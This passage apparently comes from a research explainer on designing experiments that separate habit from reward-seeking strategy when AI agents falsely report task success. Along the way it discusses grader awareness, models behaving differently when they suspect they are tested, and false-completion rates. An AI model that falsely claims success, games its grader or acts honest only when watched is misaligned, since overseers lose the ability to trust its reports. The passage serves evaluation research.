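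Training the same model with and without the faulty grader would show that the grader caused the false reports, but not whether the model made them out of habit or as a strategy, because a biased grader can reinforce either.

Researchers can learn more from retraining if they then change what the model believes its grader rewards. They could teach one copy of the retrained model that its grader now rewards claims of completion, and another copy that it rewards candor. If retraining had removed a habit, false reports should stay rare in both copies. If it had only taught a reward-seeking model what the new grader rewarded, false reports should return in the first copy.

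### Test awareness and mixed causes

A test can mislead if the model recognizes it. A strategic model that suspects it is being watched might report truthfully in every condition. Its reports wouldn't change with its interest, so it would look honest. An obedient model might notice that an experiment gives it a reason to look weak, and so act the part. Its reports would then reverse, making it look strategic even though it had no aim of its own.

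Højmark and colleagues saw models reason about their tests in this way when a prompt stated the preferences of graders and users. One model chose what the user wanted because it thought a grader would reward that choice. A test that only counted its actions would have classified it as loyal to users. Filtering out runs in which a model mentions a test doesn't fully solve the problem. The researchers cite Anthropic's finding that internal signs of grader awareness appeared in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, including some in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

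Test awareness doesn't always lead to concealment. Haroen and colleagues tested 13 open models in scenarios where they could misbehave and found none that reliably hid a bad tendency without being prompted to. The models either refused out of honesty or misbehaved while acknowledging that they were being tested. This is mild evidence that such concealment was uncommon in those models, but it doesn't rule out a model that conceals well.

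An agent's false reports can also have several causes at once. Suppose it falsely claims success in 45% of failed runs when it believes its grader rewards completion and in 27% when it believes its grader rewards candor. The 18-point difference depends on the belief. The remaining 27% could come from habit, honest mistakes, or runs in which the agent didn't adopt the new belief. By the same reasoning, a habit that didn't depend on beliefs about the grader could account for at most 9 of the 87 percentage points of broken promises in the late version of o3.

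The mix may also vary by task. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might rely on habits of pleasing the user in ordinary chat but reason about its grader in agent tasks that resemble its training. Averaging over both could make a strategy look weak everywhere when it is strong in coding and absent in conversation. Evaluators should therefore measure the four error rates in the reversed-interest design separately for each kind of task.
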